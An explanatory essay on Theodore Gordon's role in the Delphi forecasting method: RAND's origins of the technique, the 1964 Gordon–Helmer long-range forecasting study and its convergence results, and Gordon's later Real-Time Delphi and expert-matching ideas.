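# Theodore Gordon and the Delphi Method

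## What is the Delphi method, and what was Gordon's part in it?

The Delphi method is a way of collecting judgements from experts without having them meet. A research team chooses a panel of experts and sends them all the same questions, which they answer separately and anonymously. The team then sends the panel a summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and invites everyone to revise their answers. Each questionnaire sent to the whole panel and returned is a round, and the early studies often had four. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica, California, developed the method during the first two decades of the Cold War and named it, half-jokingly, after the Greek oracle at Delphi.

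Theodore J. Gordon (1930–2024) was an aerospace engineer who became a professional forecaster. With Olaf Helmer of RAND, he ran the 1964 study that made Delphi known as a forecasting tool. He later wrote a standard handbook chapter on the method and helped create an online version without rounds. He did not invent Delphi, though some of his admirers say he did.

### A worked example

In that chapter Gordon, in *The Delphi Method*, explains the procedure with an imaginary panel that has to date the first crewed landing on Mars. Suppose five experts take up his question and give these (invented) answers:

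| | First answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2035 | 2037 |
| Expert B | 2038 | 2040 |
| Expert C | 2040 | 2042 |
| Expert D | 2050 | 2045 |
| Expert E | 2080 | 2070 |
| Median | 2040 | 2042 |
| Interquartile range | 2038–2050 | 2040–2045 |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, here Expert C's. It doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, so if Expert E had written 2300, the median would still be 2040. The mean of the five answers is about 2049, later than three of the five experts' estimates. The interquartile range spans the middle half of the answers. With five answers, a common convention is to measure it from the second to the fourth, which gives 2038 to 2050 for the first round. The width of that range, twelve years, is the measure of disagreement.

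The research team now sends both figures to the panel and asks A and E, who fall outside the range, for their reasons. A writes that suitable rockets are already in testing. E gives an argument from Gordon's chapter, that robot landers can do whatever people could do on Mars, so nobody will pay to send people. The team circulates both arguments without names, and someone replies, with another argument from the chapter, that certain engineering jobs, such as building habitats for later colonists, will need people. Then everyone answers again. Gordon spreads these steps over four questionnaires, so that panelists give reasons, rebuttals and final answers in separate rounds.

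After the exchange, the interquartile range has shrunk from twelve years to five, a narrowing called convergence. The table does not show that 2042 is a better answer than 2040. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, one of the earliest general accounts of the method, wrote that when nobody can yet check the answer, researchers can say only that opinions converge. The five experts also do not represent experts in general, and Gordon warns that a panel's results do not predict even what another Delphi panel would answer.

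The range of answers narrows partly because panel members must give reasons for extreme answers. In *Analysis of the Future*, Helmer (1967) observed that members without strong convictions moved towards the median once they had to justify an extreme answer, while those who thought they had a good argument tended to keep their answer and defend it. He considered this sorting useful, but it is slightly lopsided, since Expert C never has to defend 2040, and an expert with a sound minority view who dislikes writing explanations may move towards the median with the rest. Helmer also saw a few panels split into two camps, each around its own date, perhaps because they were using different data or reading the same data differently. The median can then fall on a year that hardly anyone believes in, and the reasons are more useful than the median. Gordon held that view of Delphi generally, and counted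 the arguments for extreme positions among a study's useful products.

### What each element is for

The RAND researchers designed each part of Delphi to address a problem with committee meetings.

Anonymous, private written answers remove the advantage that the most talkative person has in a group discussion. Dalkey cited psychological studies in which that person heavily influenced the group's opinion, with no significant correlation between influence and competence in the problem. How much anonymity a study needs is less settled. Gordon at one point describes a strict form, in which no panel member knows who else is taking part, and elsewhere promises only that nobody's statements will carry a name. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, asks only for the weaker form. The difference could matter in a small field, because an expert who has seen the list of members can often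 guess who made which argument.

In controlled feedback, the research team sends the panel a summary of its answers and reasons. This reduces what Dalkey called noise, the irrelevant or repeated material that buries the useful contributions in a discussion. Gordon adds a second purpose, which is to give brilliant and dull speakers equal weight by having the team rewrite the reasons in its own words. This gives the people writing the summary a good deal of power, since an argument they misunderstand or leave out may never reach the rest of the panel.

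Iteration lets panel members answer again, which helps with stubbornness. Helmer noted that people are unwilling to abandon an opinion they have expressed in public. Iteration therefore works poorly without anonymity, which lets a Delphi panel member change a forecast from 2050 to 2045 without losing face.

The statistical summary relieves the pressure to compromise. A committee usually has to produce a statement that all its members can sign, but a median can be calculated whether or not the participants agree. Dalkey described a spread of opinions in the final round as the normal outcome. This is a little at odds with the usual description of Delphi as a technique for reaching consensus, and the inconsistency goes back to the founders. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave its purpose as obtaining the "most reliable opinion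 consensus" of a group.

Writers disagree on how many elements Delphi has. A recent account in *Ideometrics* lists the four above. Dalkey counted three, treating iteration as part of feedback. Gordon counted only two, anonymity and feedback, and called them irreducible. Because his count leaves out rounds, he could later drop them and still call the result Delphi.

### RAND before Gordon

RAND grew out of a collaboration between the US Air Force and the Douglas Aircraft Company, Gordon's future employer, shortly after the Second World War. Christian Dayé's *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America* (2020), the fullest history of RAND's work on expert forecasting, describes planners who felt that the atomic bomb had made most military experience obsolete. Extrapolating from past statistics did not help them much, because there was little relevant data and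 a single political decision could break any trend. They had to rely on the judgement of people who knew the subject. Forecasters had used expert opinion before, but according to Dayé, RAND added controlled interaction between the experts.

The researchers also tried the idea on horse racing. Gordon recalls a little-known in-house project that combined handicappers' published tips to find out how a composite forecast might beat any single tipster. Racing appealed to them because, unlike forecasts about nuclear strategy, the tips could be checked against results within a day.

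Dayé traces a precursor study to 1948 and dates the first Delphi study to 1951. In the 1951 study, a panel of experts estimated numbers of bombs for a strategic bombing campaign and revised their figures over several rounds. Dalkey later cited it as a case where opinions converged and nobody could confirm the answer. He also valued the experts' explanations of their figures, which showed how they were reasoning. These gave the researchers the outline of a model of the bombing problem, which they later worked out in detail. This suggests that asking experts for their reasons can be useful even if the final estimate is no better.

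The public had to wait twelve years to read about it, until *An Experimental Application* appeared in the journal *Management Science* in 1963. RAND's catalogue describes it as an "unrestricted abridgement and revision" of a report from a series of experiments known internally as "Project Delphi". The word "unrestricted" suggests that the delay was so long because the original report was restricted. According to *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, a survey of the literature, it was the first peer-reviewed journal article on the method.

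Between the experiment and its publication, Helmer and the logician Nicholas Rescher published a philosophical defence in a 1959 article on the epistemology of the inexact sciences. In Gordon's chapter, the founders start from this philosophical base, but Dayé dates the first trial to eight years before the article.

Helmer restated the main argument for Delphi in 1967. Public policy depends on projections of the future, but for most social and political questions no established theory can produce them. Even when economists have a formal model, someone must use intuition to choose its input assumptions, decide where it applies and interpret the results. Until better theories exist, governments will keep planning schools, cities and weapons decades ahead based on guesses. Helmer therefore argued for systematically gathering the guesses of the people who know most.

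This is a strong argument against doing nothing, but a much weaker one for choosing Delphi, since a plain average of separate answers, with no feedback, would also be systematic. Dayé also points out that when decision-makers asked experts for a way of knowing the future, the experts proposed asking experts, a circularity that the participants seem hardly to have noticed.

### The engineer from Douglas

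Gordon had no part in any of this. He joined Douglas in 1952, the year after the first Delphi study, and stayed until 1968. Glenn (2024), his long-time colleague at the Millennium Project, recounts in the tribute *A great gentle Giant has left us* that Gordon took charge of launches of early ballistic missiles and space vehicles at Cape Canaveral and managed the third stage of the Saturn rocket that went to the Moon. Cleghorn (2024) writes in *Remembering Ted Gordon* that Gordon led a team of 3,000 people as chief engineer.

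Gordon came to RAND as an outside consultant. The title page of *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) lists him as one and lists Helmer under RAND. The two wrote in September 1964 that the project had taken the past twelve months, so it began around the autumn of 1963. Gordon was then in his early thirties and would work at Douglas for several more years.

In 1968 he helped found the Institute for the Future, a non-profit organisation advising on public policy. One of his first reports there was a four-volume study of employee benefits for the chemical company DuPont, centred on a Delphi study. In 1971 he founded The Futures Group, a consultancy for companies and governments, and ran it for twenty years. In 1996 he co-founded the Millennium Project, a worldwide network of futurists, and he was still analysing one of its Delphi studies shortly before he died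 on 30 January 2024, aged 93.

### Who deserves the credit

The confusion over who invented Delphi comes partly from tributes written after Gordon's death. Glenn credited Gordon with contributing more to the methods of futures research than anyone in history, and listed ten techniques, with Delphi first. In The Millennium Project's *In Loving Memory of Ted Gordon*, a collection of messages from colleagues, Zhouying Jin of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences lists the same techniques in the same order, but says Gordon invented them. It seems that a list of his contributions was repeated as a list of his inventions. Jin's message also misprints the year of his death as 2014 instead of 2024.

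In his own chapter on the method, Gordon writes that Helmer, Rescher, Dalkey "and others at RAND" developed it, and he does not include himself among them. This is strong evidence, because Delphi was the technique he was best known for and he had every reason to claim a share in its development if he thought he had one. Dayé, who interviewed both Gordon and Rescher for his book, names the same three men as the chief creators, and the dates alone are nearly enough to rule Gordon out.

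Other short accounts leave out some of the contributors. *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment*, a photograph caption from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, credits Helmer, Dalkey and others. The Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* names only Helmer, a founder of the institute, and places the invention in the late 1950s, some years too late. Helmer was the only person involved in all three parts of the documented work, which these accounts don't distinguish. He wrote up the bombing experiment with Dalkey, made the philosophical case with Rescher, and took the method to long-range forecasting with Gordon.

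Gordon did claim too much when he called the 1964 report "the first published Delphi study" in his chapter. The report's section on its method cites Dalkey and Helmer's 1963 article. Cleghorn more safely calls him co-author of the first large-scale Delphi study. The Millennium Project's *Theodore J. Gordon*, his official biography, makes the same limited claim and adds that he did early research on the method at RAND.

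Even there, Gordon shares the credit. His name comes first on the report, but alphabetical order would explain that, and Helmer brought more than a decade of experience with the method. The two also thanked Dalkey for advice and Bernice Brown for doing much of the recording and analysis of the answers. It is easier to defend the claim that Gordon helped make the method's reputation than any claim that he helped invent it, because by Dayé's account this study, rather than the bombing experiment, became the model for how to use Delphi.

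## How did the 1964 RAND study work, and what did it show?

Gordon and Helmer wanted a picture of the world ten to fifty years ahead, because many of RAND's recommendations concerned plans that reached that far. They also wanted practice in long-term forecasting, because they saw almost no tested techniques for it. They judged that the outcome had "in no way been spectacular", though they thought it mildly successful. The study was more influential than that assessment suggests. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* traces much of the early impetus behind futures research to the studies that RAND and the engineering company TRW ran in the mid-1960s.

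### Six panels, four questionnaires

The research team set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons. It approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire. RAND employed 35 of the 82 and used another 7 as consultants, so slightly more than half of the experts had ties to RAND. Six of the other 40 were Europeans.

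Each panel received four questionnaires, roughly two months apart. The war panel answered its first in June 1963 and its last in January 1964, so the project must have started a few months earlier than the report's dating implies. On average, each panel returned 14.5 completed forms per round. The six panels had 82 members in total, fewer than 14 each on average, so some people must have answered for more than one panel. The team had sent everyone all six questionnaires, with the one for their own panel on coloured paper, and some volunteered to fill in others.

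The team first asked the science panel to list inventions and discoveries that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. It worried that extrapolating from current technology would miss sudden advances, and reasoned that if need drives invention, a list of needs might point to some of them. The team reduced the replies to 49 items.

In the second questionnaire, each expert divided 100 percentage points for each item among a series of periods, from the mid-1960s to an open-ended one after 2013. The team used these to calculate the year by which each expert gave the item an even chance of having happened, then took the median and interquartile range of the panel's years. In the third and fourth questionnaires, the experts named the even-chance year directly. The third also asked anyone whose date was unusually early or late to explain why.

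### Two items, round by round

Gordon and Helmer illustrate the procedure with the histories of two items, chemical control of hereditary defects and drugs that alter personality.

| Questionnaire | Hereditary defects: median (interquartile range) | Width | Personality drugs: median (interquartile range) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1993 (1982–2033) | 51 years | 2050 (1984–2050) | 66 years |
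| Third | 2000 (1989–2015) | 26 years | 2000 (1980–2033) | 53 years |
| Fourth | 2000 (1990–2010) | 20 years | 1983 (1980–2000) | 20 years |

The first item started as "chemical control over heredity", which could cover anything from curing one disease to redesigning the species. The team narrowed it to hereditary defects, and in the last round to the feasibility, "not necessarily acceptance", of correcting some of them by modifying genes. It also relayed a minority argument that the date would be later because treatment would have to take place in the embryo, which doctors could not reach, so gestation outside the womb would have to come first. The median estimate stayed at the year 2000, and the range shrank a little at both ends.

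The median for the drugs item changed much more strangely, moving a total of 67 years in two steps. In the second questionnaire, the median and the upper end of the range were both 2050, so at least about a quarter of the answers must have been 2050, probably because the team used that year for the open-ended last period. Before the final round, the team circulated an argument for a late date, namely that research on such drugs had barely begun and that hostile public opinion would slow it. The median still moved 17 years earlier.

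The circulated argument can't explain that shift. The change in wording might explain it, since the item had grown from "popular use of personality control drugs" into a long description that excluded narcotics and alcohol and asked for "specific changes in personality characteristics". People had also joined and left the panel. Gordon and Helmer only conjecture that sharper wording helped narrow the ranges, and they are even less sure what moved the medians.

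### Where the research team used its discretion

After the second questionnaire, the team judged that the science panel had reached a reasonable consensus on 10 of the 49 items. One was reliable weather forecasts, with a median of 1975 and a range of 1972 to 1988. The team announced the panel's view as "not within 5 but within 35 years" and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to explain why. Gordon and Helmer give no numerical threshold for consensus, but they accepted a 16-year range for the weather item and later called the two 20-year ranges in the table reasonably narrow.

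From the other 39 items, the team chose 17 that it thought worth pursuing and dropped the remaining 22, which were also disputed. It reworded some of the 17 because it suspected that the experts disagreed more about the question than about the facts. The panel had little say in this selection, which affects what readers of the results will think the experts agreed on.

Rewording a question could also change what the panel was estimating. The team first asked the automation panel when computing machines would become "the most significant intelligence on earth". It then asked instead when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the range was 1985–2025. In the last questionnaire, the team added that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the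 range narrowed to 1984–2000.

Gordon and Helmer give this as an example of what they hoped rewording would achieve, though they admit they found no general pattern of success. The final clarification looks useful because it settled what would count as comprehension. The earlier change is harder to count as progress towards consensus, since a machine could pass an IQ test long before it became the most significant intelligence on earth.

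### How far opinions converged

For each question that it asked the science, automation, space and weapons panels more than once, the team divided the width of the final interquartile range by the width of the first. The median ratio was almost exactly 5/8, so a typical range of 24 years would have shrunk to 15. The panel medians were .60 for science, .73 for automation, .63 for space and .61 for weapons.

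These figures leave out the population panel, whose membership changed too much for a comparison to mean much, and the disputed items the team had dropped. Gordon and Helmer say they cannot guess whether opinions on those items would have converged. Some disagreements remained after all the rounds. The science and automation panels both estimated when a human brain would be linked directly to a computer. The science panel's median was 2020, with a range from 1990 to "never", and the automation panel's was 2010, with a range from 1985 to 2600.

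The study could not establish why opinions converged. Gordon and Helmer described the feedback as a mild, anonymous form of social pressure, and they wanted further research to compare such pressure with persuasive reasoning as a cause of convergence. They had no control group that answered the questions again without seeing the summary. A small RAND experiment in the same year, which used almanac-style questions, did include such a group. Brown (1968) reports in *Delphi Process* that people who received feedback converged more sharply, but those who received none also converged when they answered a second time. Some of the narrowing in the larger study may therefore have come from repeating the questions.

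Outside events may also have changed some answers. Between June 1963 and January 1964, the war panel's estimates of the chance of another major war within ten years tended to fall, although the median stayed at 10 per cent. Nobody who answered both times raised their estimate, and the median reduction was a fifth of the original figure. Gordon and Helmer attributed the decline to events during those seven months.

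The same panel's answers show that a change in a median can be misleading. Each member estimated how far the risk of war would fall if governments vigorously pursued the measures he or she favoured. The panel's median estimate of the ten-year risk fell by 75 per cent, but the median of the individual reductions was only 25 per cent. Suppose, for example, that three people estimate the risk at 2, 10 and 12 per cent without the measures and at 1.5, 2.5 and 9 per cent with them. The median falls from 10 to 2.5 per cent, a drop of 75 per cent, although two of the three people lowered their own estimates by only 25 per cent.

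### Disagreement grew with distance

The clearest pattern in the results was that forecasts were more spread out for more distant events. If an event's median date was *x* years away, its interquartile range was on average about *x* years wide. The median lay about a third of the way along the range, so the range ran from about 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years ahead.

By this rule, an event with a median date of 2000, which was 36 years away in 1964, would have a range of 24 to 60 years ahead, or 1988 to 2024. The late end is always two and a half times as far away as the early end. Individual experts' uncertainty grew in a similar way. The year by which they felt 90 per cent confident an event would happen was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year by which they gave it an even chance.

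This average has many exceptions. The space panel's ranges for events less than 15 years away were remarkably narrow, which Gordon and Helmer attribute to the firm timetables of the space programmes. They call the narrowness of a range its "precision", which can suggest accuracy, but they measured only agreement.

The weapons panel's answers help explain some of the disagreement. Its members estimated two dates for each weapon, one assuming unchanged policy and one assuming a crash programme. They expected a crash programme to cut the wait by at least half for more than half of the weapons. They then gave a single date for each weapon, which required guessing what the government would do. Precision, in Gordon and Helmer's sense, was about 30 per cent lower for these single dates than for the dates that assumed unchanged policy. Experts who agree about the engineering can give very different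 dates if they expect different political decisions.

Gordon and Helmer used the medians to sketch the world in 1984, 2000 and 2100. In 1984 there would be 4.3 billion people, routine organ transplants and a permanent base on the Moon. By 2000 people would have landed on Mars, and automated communication would have produced a universal language. The predictions had a mixed record, though RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) finds that many came true.

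Gordon and Helmer wrote their sketches of 1984 and 2000 with more confidence than the panel's answers supported. The panel gave an event with a median date of 1984 only an even chance of happening by then, but Gordon and Helmer described such events in the plain future tense. If ten independent events each have an even chance, the chance that all ten happen is less than one in a thousand. Gordon and Helmer were more careful about 2100, which they sketched as a set of things that thoughtful people found conceivable.

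### What the authors thought they had done badly

Gordon and Helmer spent several pages discussing the faults of their procedure, and tried to separate those that better planning could fix from those inherent in the method.

Some of the study's problems were organisational. Experts dropped out and others joined after the first round, which probably impeded convergence. A contract with the participants might have kept the panels more stable. The two months between questionnaires were also too long, which contributed to the dropouts and gave people time to change their minds for reasons unrelated to the feedback. Gordon and Helmer thought they could have cut the interval to one month, perhaps by leaving out the overseas experts. Gordon later did away with rounds altogether.

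Ambiguity was a more serious problem. Gordon and Helmer conceded that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous. They considered some of this unavoidable, because experts will not put up with questions written like legal contracts, but they also blamed themselves for asking for a single date when a development was bound to be gradual. Ambiguity makes a question harder to answer and the resulting forecast harder to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at past long-range forecasting exercises and found that many of the forecasts were too imprecise for anyone to judge their accuracy.

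The experts' competence was uneven because each panel's questions covered a wide field, and volunteers from other panels diluted the answers further. For later studies, Gordon and Helmer proposed having everyone answer every question and rate their own competence on each, which they preferred to letting people leave questions blank. They recognised that two people's ratings might not be comparable. Brown, who had analysed many of the answers, uses the study's population question to explain Delphi and includes self-ratings from 1 to 4 in the procedure. She says that she has simplified the example, but readers could easily mistake her account for a record of what the panel did.

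Delphi was supposed to weigh arguments, so the most damaging criticism was that the median and the interquartile range favour the majority over the lone forecaster who may turn out to be right. Gordon and Helmer replied that Delphi rejects an unusual opinion only if its holder fails to justify it to the panel. But they admitted that they had not lived up to this, and that they should have pressed harder for the minority's reasons and let the panel criticise them, even if that meant another round.

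The panel expected the population to grow much more slowly than a simple extrapolation of the past would suggest, and its median forecast implied that the population would level off without famine. Brown lists the experts' reasons. Those with low estimates cited birth control, prosperity, education, and losses from war and disease. Those with high estimates cited medical advances, resistance to birth control, better farming, and a world government that would distribute food efficiently. Gordon and Helmer noted the doubts about birth control and food distribution, and wondered whether the panel would have stayed so optimistic after another round or two of examining such reasons.

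### Can a forecast be right if announcing it changes the outcome?

One panel member raised a logical objection. If experts announce that war is likely, governments may take precautions that make it less likely. The announcement then changes the probability of war, so it seems that nobody can state that probability correctly.

Gordon and Helmer answered mathematically. Let *x* be the probability that the forecaster announces, and let *f*(*x*) be the probability of the event once people have heard the announcement. If the announcement has no effect, *f*(*x*) is the same for every *x*. If the forecast is self-fulfilling, *f*(*x*) rises as *x* rises, and if it is self-defeating, *f*(*x*) falls. An announcement is consistent when the announced probability is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that *f*(*x*) = *x*.

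In an invented case, *f*(*x*) = 0.3 − 0.2*x*. If a forecaster announces a 30 per cent risk of war, people take precautions that reduce the risk to 24 per cent, so the forecast is wrong. Announcing 24 per cent is also wrong, because people relax a little and the risk becomes 25.2 per cent. The consistent forecast satisfies *x* = 0.3 − 0.2*x*, so 1.2*x* = 0.3 and *x* = 0.25. If the forecaster announces 25 per cent, the risk after everyone has reacted is 25 per cent.

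Gordon and Helmer say that such a point always exists, and that a self-defeating forecast has exactly one. They assume without saying so that *f* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so *f*(*x*) cannot be below *x* at 0 or above it at 1, and a continuous curve must meet the line *f*(*x*) = *x* somewhere in that range.

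If *f* jumps, a self-defeating forecast may have no consistent value. Suppose a government takes precautions only if the announced risk is at least 20 per cent, and that the true risk is 10 per cent with precautions and 30 per cent without them. Every possible forecast is then wrong, because announcing less than 20 per cent leaves the risk at 30 per cent, and announcing 20 per cent or more reduces it to 10. A self-fulfilling forecast has at least one consistent value even if *f* jumps, because *f* is rising, but it may have several. For example, a bank run might remain unlikely if a trusted forecaster calls it unlikely, but become almost certain if the forecaster calls it almost certain. Both forecasts would be correct, so the forecaster would in effect be choosing the outcome.

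Herbert Simon had already published a more detailed version of the argument in a 1954 article on election predictions, which Gordon and Helmer acknowledge in a footnote. The argument resolves the circularity objection whenever a consistent value exists, but the forecaster still has to know how people will react. A Delphi study adds another difficulty because each expert supplies one answer and the research team publishes the median, so no expert controls the published figure.

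The argument also doesn't remove the temptation to give a strategic answer. Gordon and Helmer agreed that an expert might have to choose between saying what is true and saying what would do good if people believed it. They "emphatically" rejected the suggestion that publishing their own panels' answers might affect the course of history. But they used those answers to warn of war, unequal distribution of food and social upheaval from automation, and called for a major effort to prevent them.

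## How did Gordon later change the method?

Gordon set out his later view of Delphi in a chapter for a handbook of forecasting methods. The handbook's third version, Glenn and Gordon's *Futures Research Methodology* (2009), has 39 chapters, and Gordon wrote or co-wrote more than a dozen of them. Other writers usually cite a first version of the Delphi chapter from 1994, and its contents are consistent with that date. The main sample study dates from early 1993, most of the works in the bibliography are no later than that, and one example uses the exchange rate of the German mark. Gordon kept adding to the text until at least September 2008.

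Gordon treated only anonymity and feedback as essential, which made rounds optional. Rounds were slow, and he estimated that one could easily take three weeks and a three-round study at least three to four months. People also dropped out, as they had in 1964. In the 1993 study, on population and the environment, the research team sent out 76 questionnaires and received 42 replies. Only 25 of those 42 people answered the second round.

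Gordon had already tried some ways to avoid a second questionnaire. In some studies, senior staff interviewed experts one at a time and told each one about the consensus emerging from earlier interviews, a technique he called "feed-forward". Gordon conceded that this made the interviews differ from one another, but he accepted it because he wanted ideas from the experts rather than statistics.

His company also had a conference-room voting machine, the PC Voter. Each participant turned one knob to answer a question and another to show how confident they were. The computer gave less weight to less confident answers and displayed the spread of answers on a screen. Gordon found it useful for topics likely to provoke strong emotions, such as executive pay when the executives were in the room. The votes were private, but anyone who joined the discussion afterwards gave up their anonymity.

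Gordon was flexible about anonymity in other ways too. In his chapter, he allowed for both the strict form and the weaker one. Later, impressed by prediction markets, where people bet on future events, he suggested letting panel members sign some of their contributions or win prizes for accurate forecasts. Signing might attract busy experts, but it would also restore some of the influence of reputation that Delphi was meant to remove.

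### Disagreement as a result

Gordon's Mars example, with its reasons and rebuttals, describes the kind of debate he and Helmer had already wanted in 1964, but the purpose had changed. The RAND researchers had sought consensus because they thought experts who agreed were more likely to be right. In the handbook, Gordon wrote that consensus now mattered less to many investigators, and that a useful product of Delphi was the "crystallization of reasons for disagreement".

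Gordon asked analysts to report the spread of answers as well as the median, and to take special care when the answers formed two clusters. In 2002 and 2003 the Millennium Project asked a panel to rate actions that might bring peace to the Middle East. It analysed the answers from Arab countries and from Israel separately as well as together. A single median for the whole panel would have hidden the division that the study was about. The project then wrote scenarios that started from the points of agreement.

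The panel in the 1993 study thought it fairly unlikely that two children per family would become the norm in most of the developing world within 25 years, but expected a large effect on population growth if it did. The team therefore asked for policies that would make it more likely. One reply was that existing family planning policies, with enough money and effort, should make the two-child norm almost universal in that time. Another was that such policies would have to be coercive unless poverty and infant mortality fell and women's education improved. A planner can learn more from these replies than from the average rating, because they identify what the forecast depends on.

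Gordon had a way to find out which disagreements among experts make a practical difference. If experts disagree about a number that goes into a quantitative model, the team can run the model with the highest and lowest estimates and compare the results. For instance, Gordon used the number of Americans over 70 in 2050 as an example of something to calculate rather than ask a panel. Experts might disagree sharply about future birth rates, but this would hardly change the result, because everyone who will be over 70 in 2050 had already been born when he wrote. Different estimates of death rates or immigration would change it, so the team should examine why experts disagree about those. The check needs a reasonably good model, and two disagreements that make little difference separately may matter together.

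Gordon also advised against asking experts for a single figure that depends on many factors. When experts are asked to estimate the future size of a market, they may be thinking of different factors, such as prices, fashions or competitors, and nobody will know which. He preferred to ask which developments could affect the market, how likely each was and how much it would change sales, and then to calculate the total.

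When developments affect one another, a forecaster can use cross-impact analysis, which Gordon devised with Helmer in the 1960s. Experts estimate the probability of each event, and then how much that probability would rise or fall if each of the other events happened. For example, a cheap new battery would raise the probability that most new cars are electric.

### Matching questions to experts

Gordon said the central question on the Delphi frontier was how to get each question to the people most likely to answer it well. Who those people are depends partly on the kind of question. Someone who works at the frontier of a field may be good at judging when a development will happen, but whether it should happen is partly a moral or political question, and judging how to bring it about requires knowledge of practical politics.

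Finding experts for a panel is hard because a literature search misses people who have not published, and asking experts to recommend others can produce a clique. Gordon suggested making a table of the skills a study needs and marking who would supply each one. He wrote that most panels had 15 to 35 members.

After the 1964 study, Gordon and Helmer had proposed that everyone should answer every question and rate their own competence. In the handbook, Gordon raised three objections to this. First, many questions may have no experts. Second, where there are experts, he doubted that their answers should always count for more, since if they could answer the questions about poverty, they should have done so already. Third, people with good suggestions might keep quiet rather than admit that they know little about the subject. The objection about poverty is too broad, because it is also an argument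 against choosing a panel of experts. Gordon did not reject self-assessment entirely, since participants used the second knob on the PC Voter to enter something very similar.

In his "lock-and-key" approach, panel members fill in a profile of their occupation, discipline and interests when they join, instead of rating their own expertise. For each question, the research team chooses which attributes it wants and how much weight to give each. In Gordon's example, the ideal person is a materials scientist who is also a generalist, with experience of science policy and technological forecasting. The table shows the points each of five respondents earns, with the weight of each attribute in brackets.

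| | Scientist (5) | Materials (10) | Generalist (3) | Science policy (2) | Technological forecasting (1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | – | – | – | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Respondent 2 | 5 | 10 | 3 | – | – | 18 |
| Respondent 3 | 5 | – | 3 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Respondent 4 | – | 10 | 3 | – | – | 13 |
| Respondent 5 | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

Respondent 2 is a scientist, works on materials and is a generalist, so scores 5 + 10 + 3 = 18. Respondent 1 knows about policy and forecasting but nothing else on the list, and scores 2 + 1 = 3. The question goes to the people with the highest scores.

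The result depends heavily on the weights, which the research team has to invent. Respondent 3, who knows nothing about materials, scores 11 and would rank above a materials specialist with none of the other attributes, who would score 10. The result also depends on the cut-off. Gordon suggested that a team might require 90 per cent of the maximum score, which here would be 18.9 out of 21, and even Respondent 2 would miss it.

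Gordon also considered asking increasingly hard questions so that people could disqualify themselves. For example, before asking whether the American electoral college will change, the team would ask whether the respondent had thought much about how the country elects presidents, and then whether he or she could name three other ways of doing it. Anyone who answered no would go no further. He worried that writing such precise questions would take too much work.

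Gordon saw several problems with choosing people by their record. One way is to test them first, for example by asking for yesterday's exchange rate for the mark before asking about the future rate. Many experts might resent being tested, and a person can know yesterday's rate without having any idea of next year's. The other way is to use a "batting average", the share of a person's past forecasts that came true. This takes years to build up, and people will have made different numbers of forecasts. It is also often hard to tell, even afterwards, whether a forecast came true, which was a problem with the ambiguous questions of 1964. A plain batting average also rewards people who forecast only easy things, a flaw Gordon did not mention.

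### Delphi without rounds

Real-Time Delphi began in 2004 with a grant from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to Articulate Software, a small company in San Francisco, to find a faster way of collecting judgements in tactical situations. Its chief executive, Adam Pease, worked on the problem with Gordon. In *RT Delphi*, Gordon and Pease (2006) presented a Delphi study without rounds and tried it out by asking which strategies should have priority against terrorist attacks by a single deranged individual.

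A respondent answers a question in an online questionnaire. The software then recalculates the group's average or median and displays it with the number of people who have answered. The respondent can also open a window with everyone's reasons. If the answer is far from the group's, the software puts a marker beside it and prompts the respondent to explain it. The respondent can then change the answer, add an argument or leave everything as it is.

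Participants who return a minute or a week later see the same form instead of a second questionnaire. Their earlier answers are filled in, and the group's figures and reasons are up to date. They can revise any answer as often as they like until the research team closes the study. A group with laptops in one room might finish in about twenty minutes, while a worldwide panel might take several weeks.

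The display can show how answers are distributed as well as their average. In Gordon's example, the software sorts 60 answers between 10 and 100 into five bands of equal width. The bands contain 14, 18, 13, 13 and 2 answers, from lowest to highest. The average is about 47, but the bands show that opinion is spread fairly evenly over most of the scale, with very little support for the top.

Murray Turoff, another early Delphi researcher, had already run a computer conference in the early 1970s in which people in different places answered anonymously, whenever they chose, and saw the results as they came in. Gordon cites this work in the handbook. He turned the idea into a practical form of Delphi that other people could use over the web.

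A drawback of dropping rounds is that people no longer respond to the same information. Steiner (2026) points this out about Durvey, a newer platform that works in a similar way, in *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*. The five invented experts who dated the first Mars landing show how large the effect can be. Their first answers were 2035, 2038, 2040, 2050 and 2080. Suppose they log in one after another and nobody has yet revised an answer. The table gives the median of the answers already on the site when each expert arrives.

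| | If A answers first and E last | If E answers first and A last |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | none | 2045 |
| Expert B | 2035 | 2050 |
| Expert C | 2036.5 | 2065 |
| Expert D | 2038 | 2080 |
| Expert E | 2039 | none |

In a study with rounds, all five experts would see a median of 2040. Without rounds, Expert C might see a figure almost four years earlier than her own estimate or 25 years later, depending only on who logged in first. If the experts give some weight to what they see, the login order could also affect the final result.

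The problem shrinks if people return near the end, when they all see roughly the same figures. Gordon thought rewards might bring them back more often. As another remedy, Durvey lets research teams hide the group's results until a certain number of people have answered. It can also prevent revisions until everyone has responded, which in effect brings back rounds.

The research team also no longer rewrites the panel's reasons, because panel members can read one another's immediately. This removes the risk that a summary will distort or omit an argument, but fluently written arguments again have an advantage. Steiner notes that Durvey can let participants "like" comments to bring out the arguments that resonate most. This is close to the opposite of what Gordon wanted from feedback, since arguments for a minority view will probably get fewer likes.

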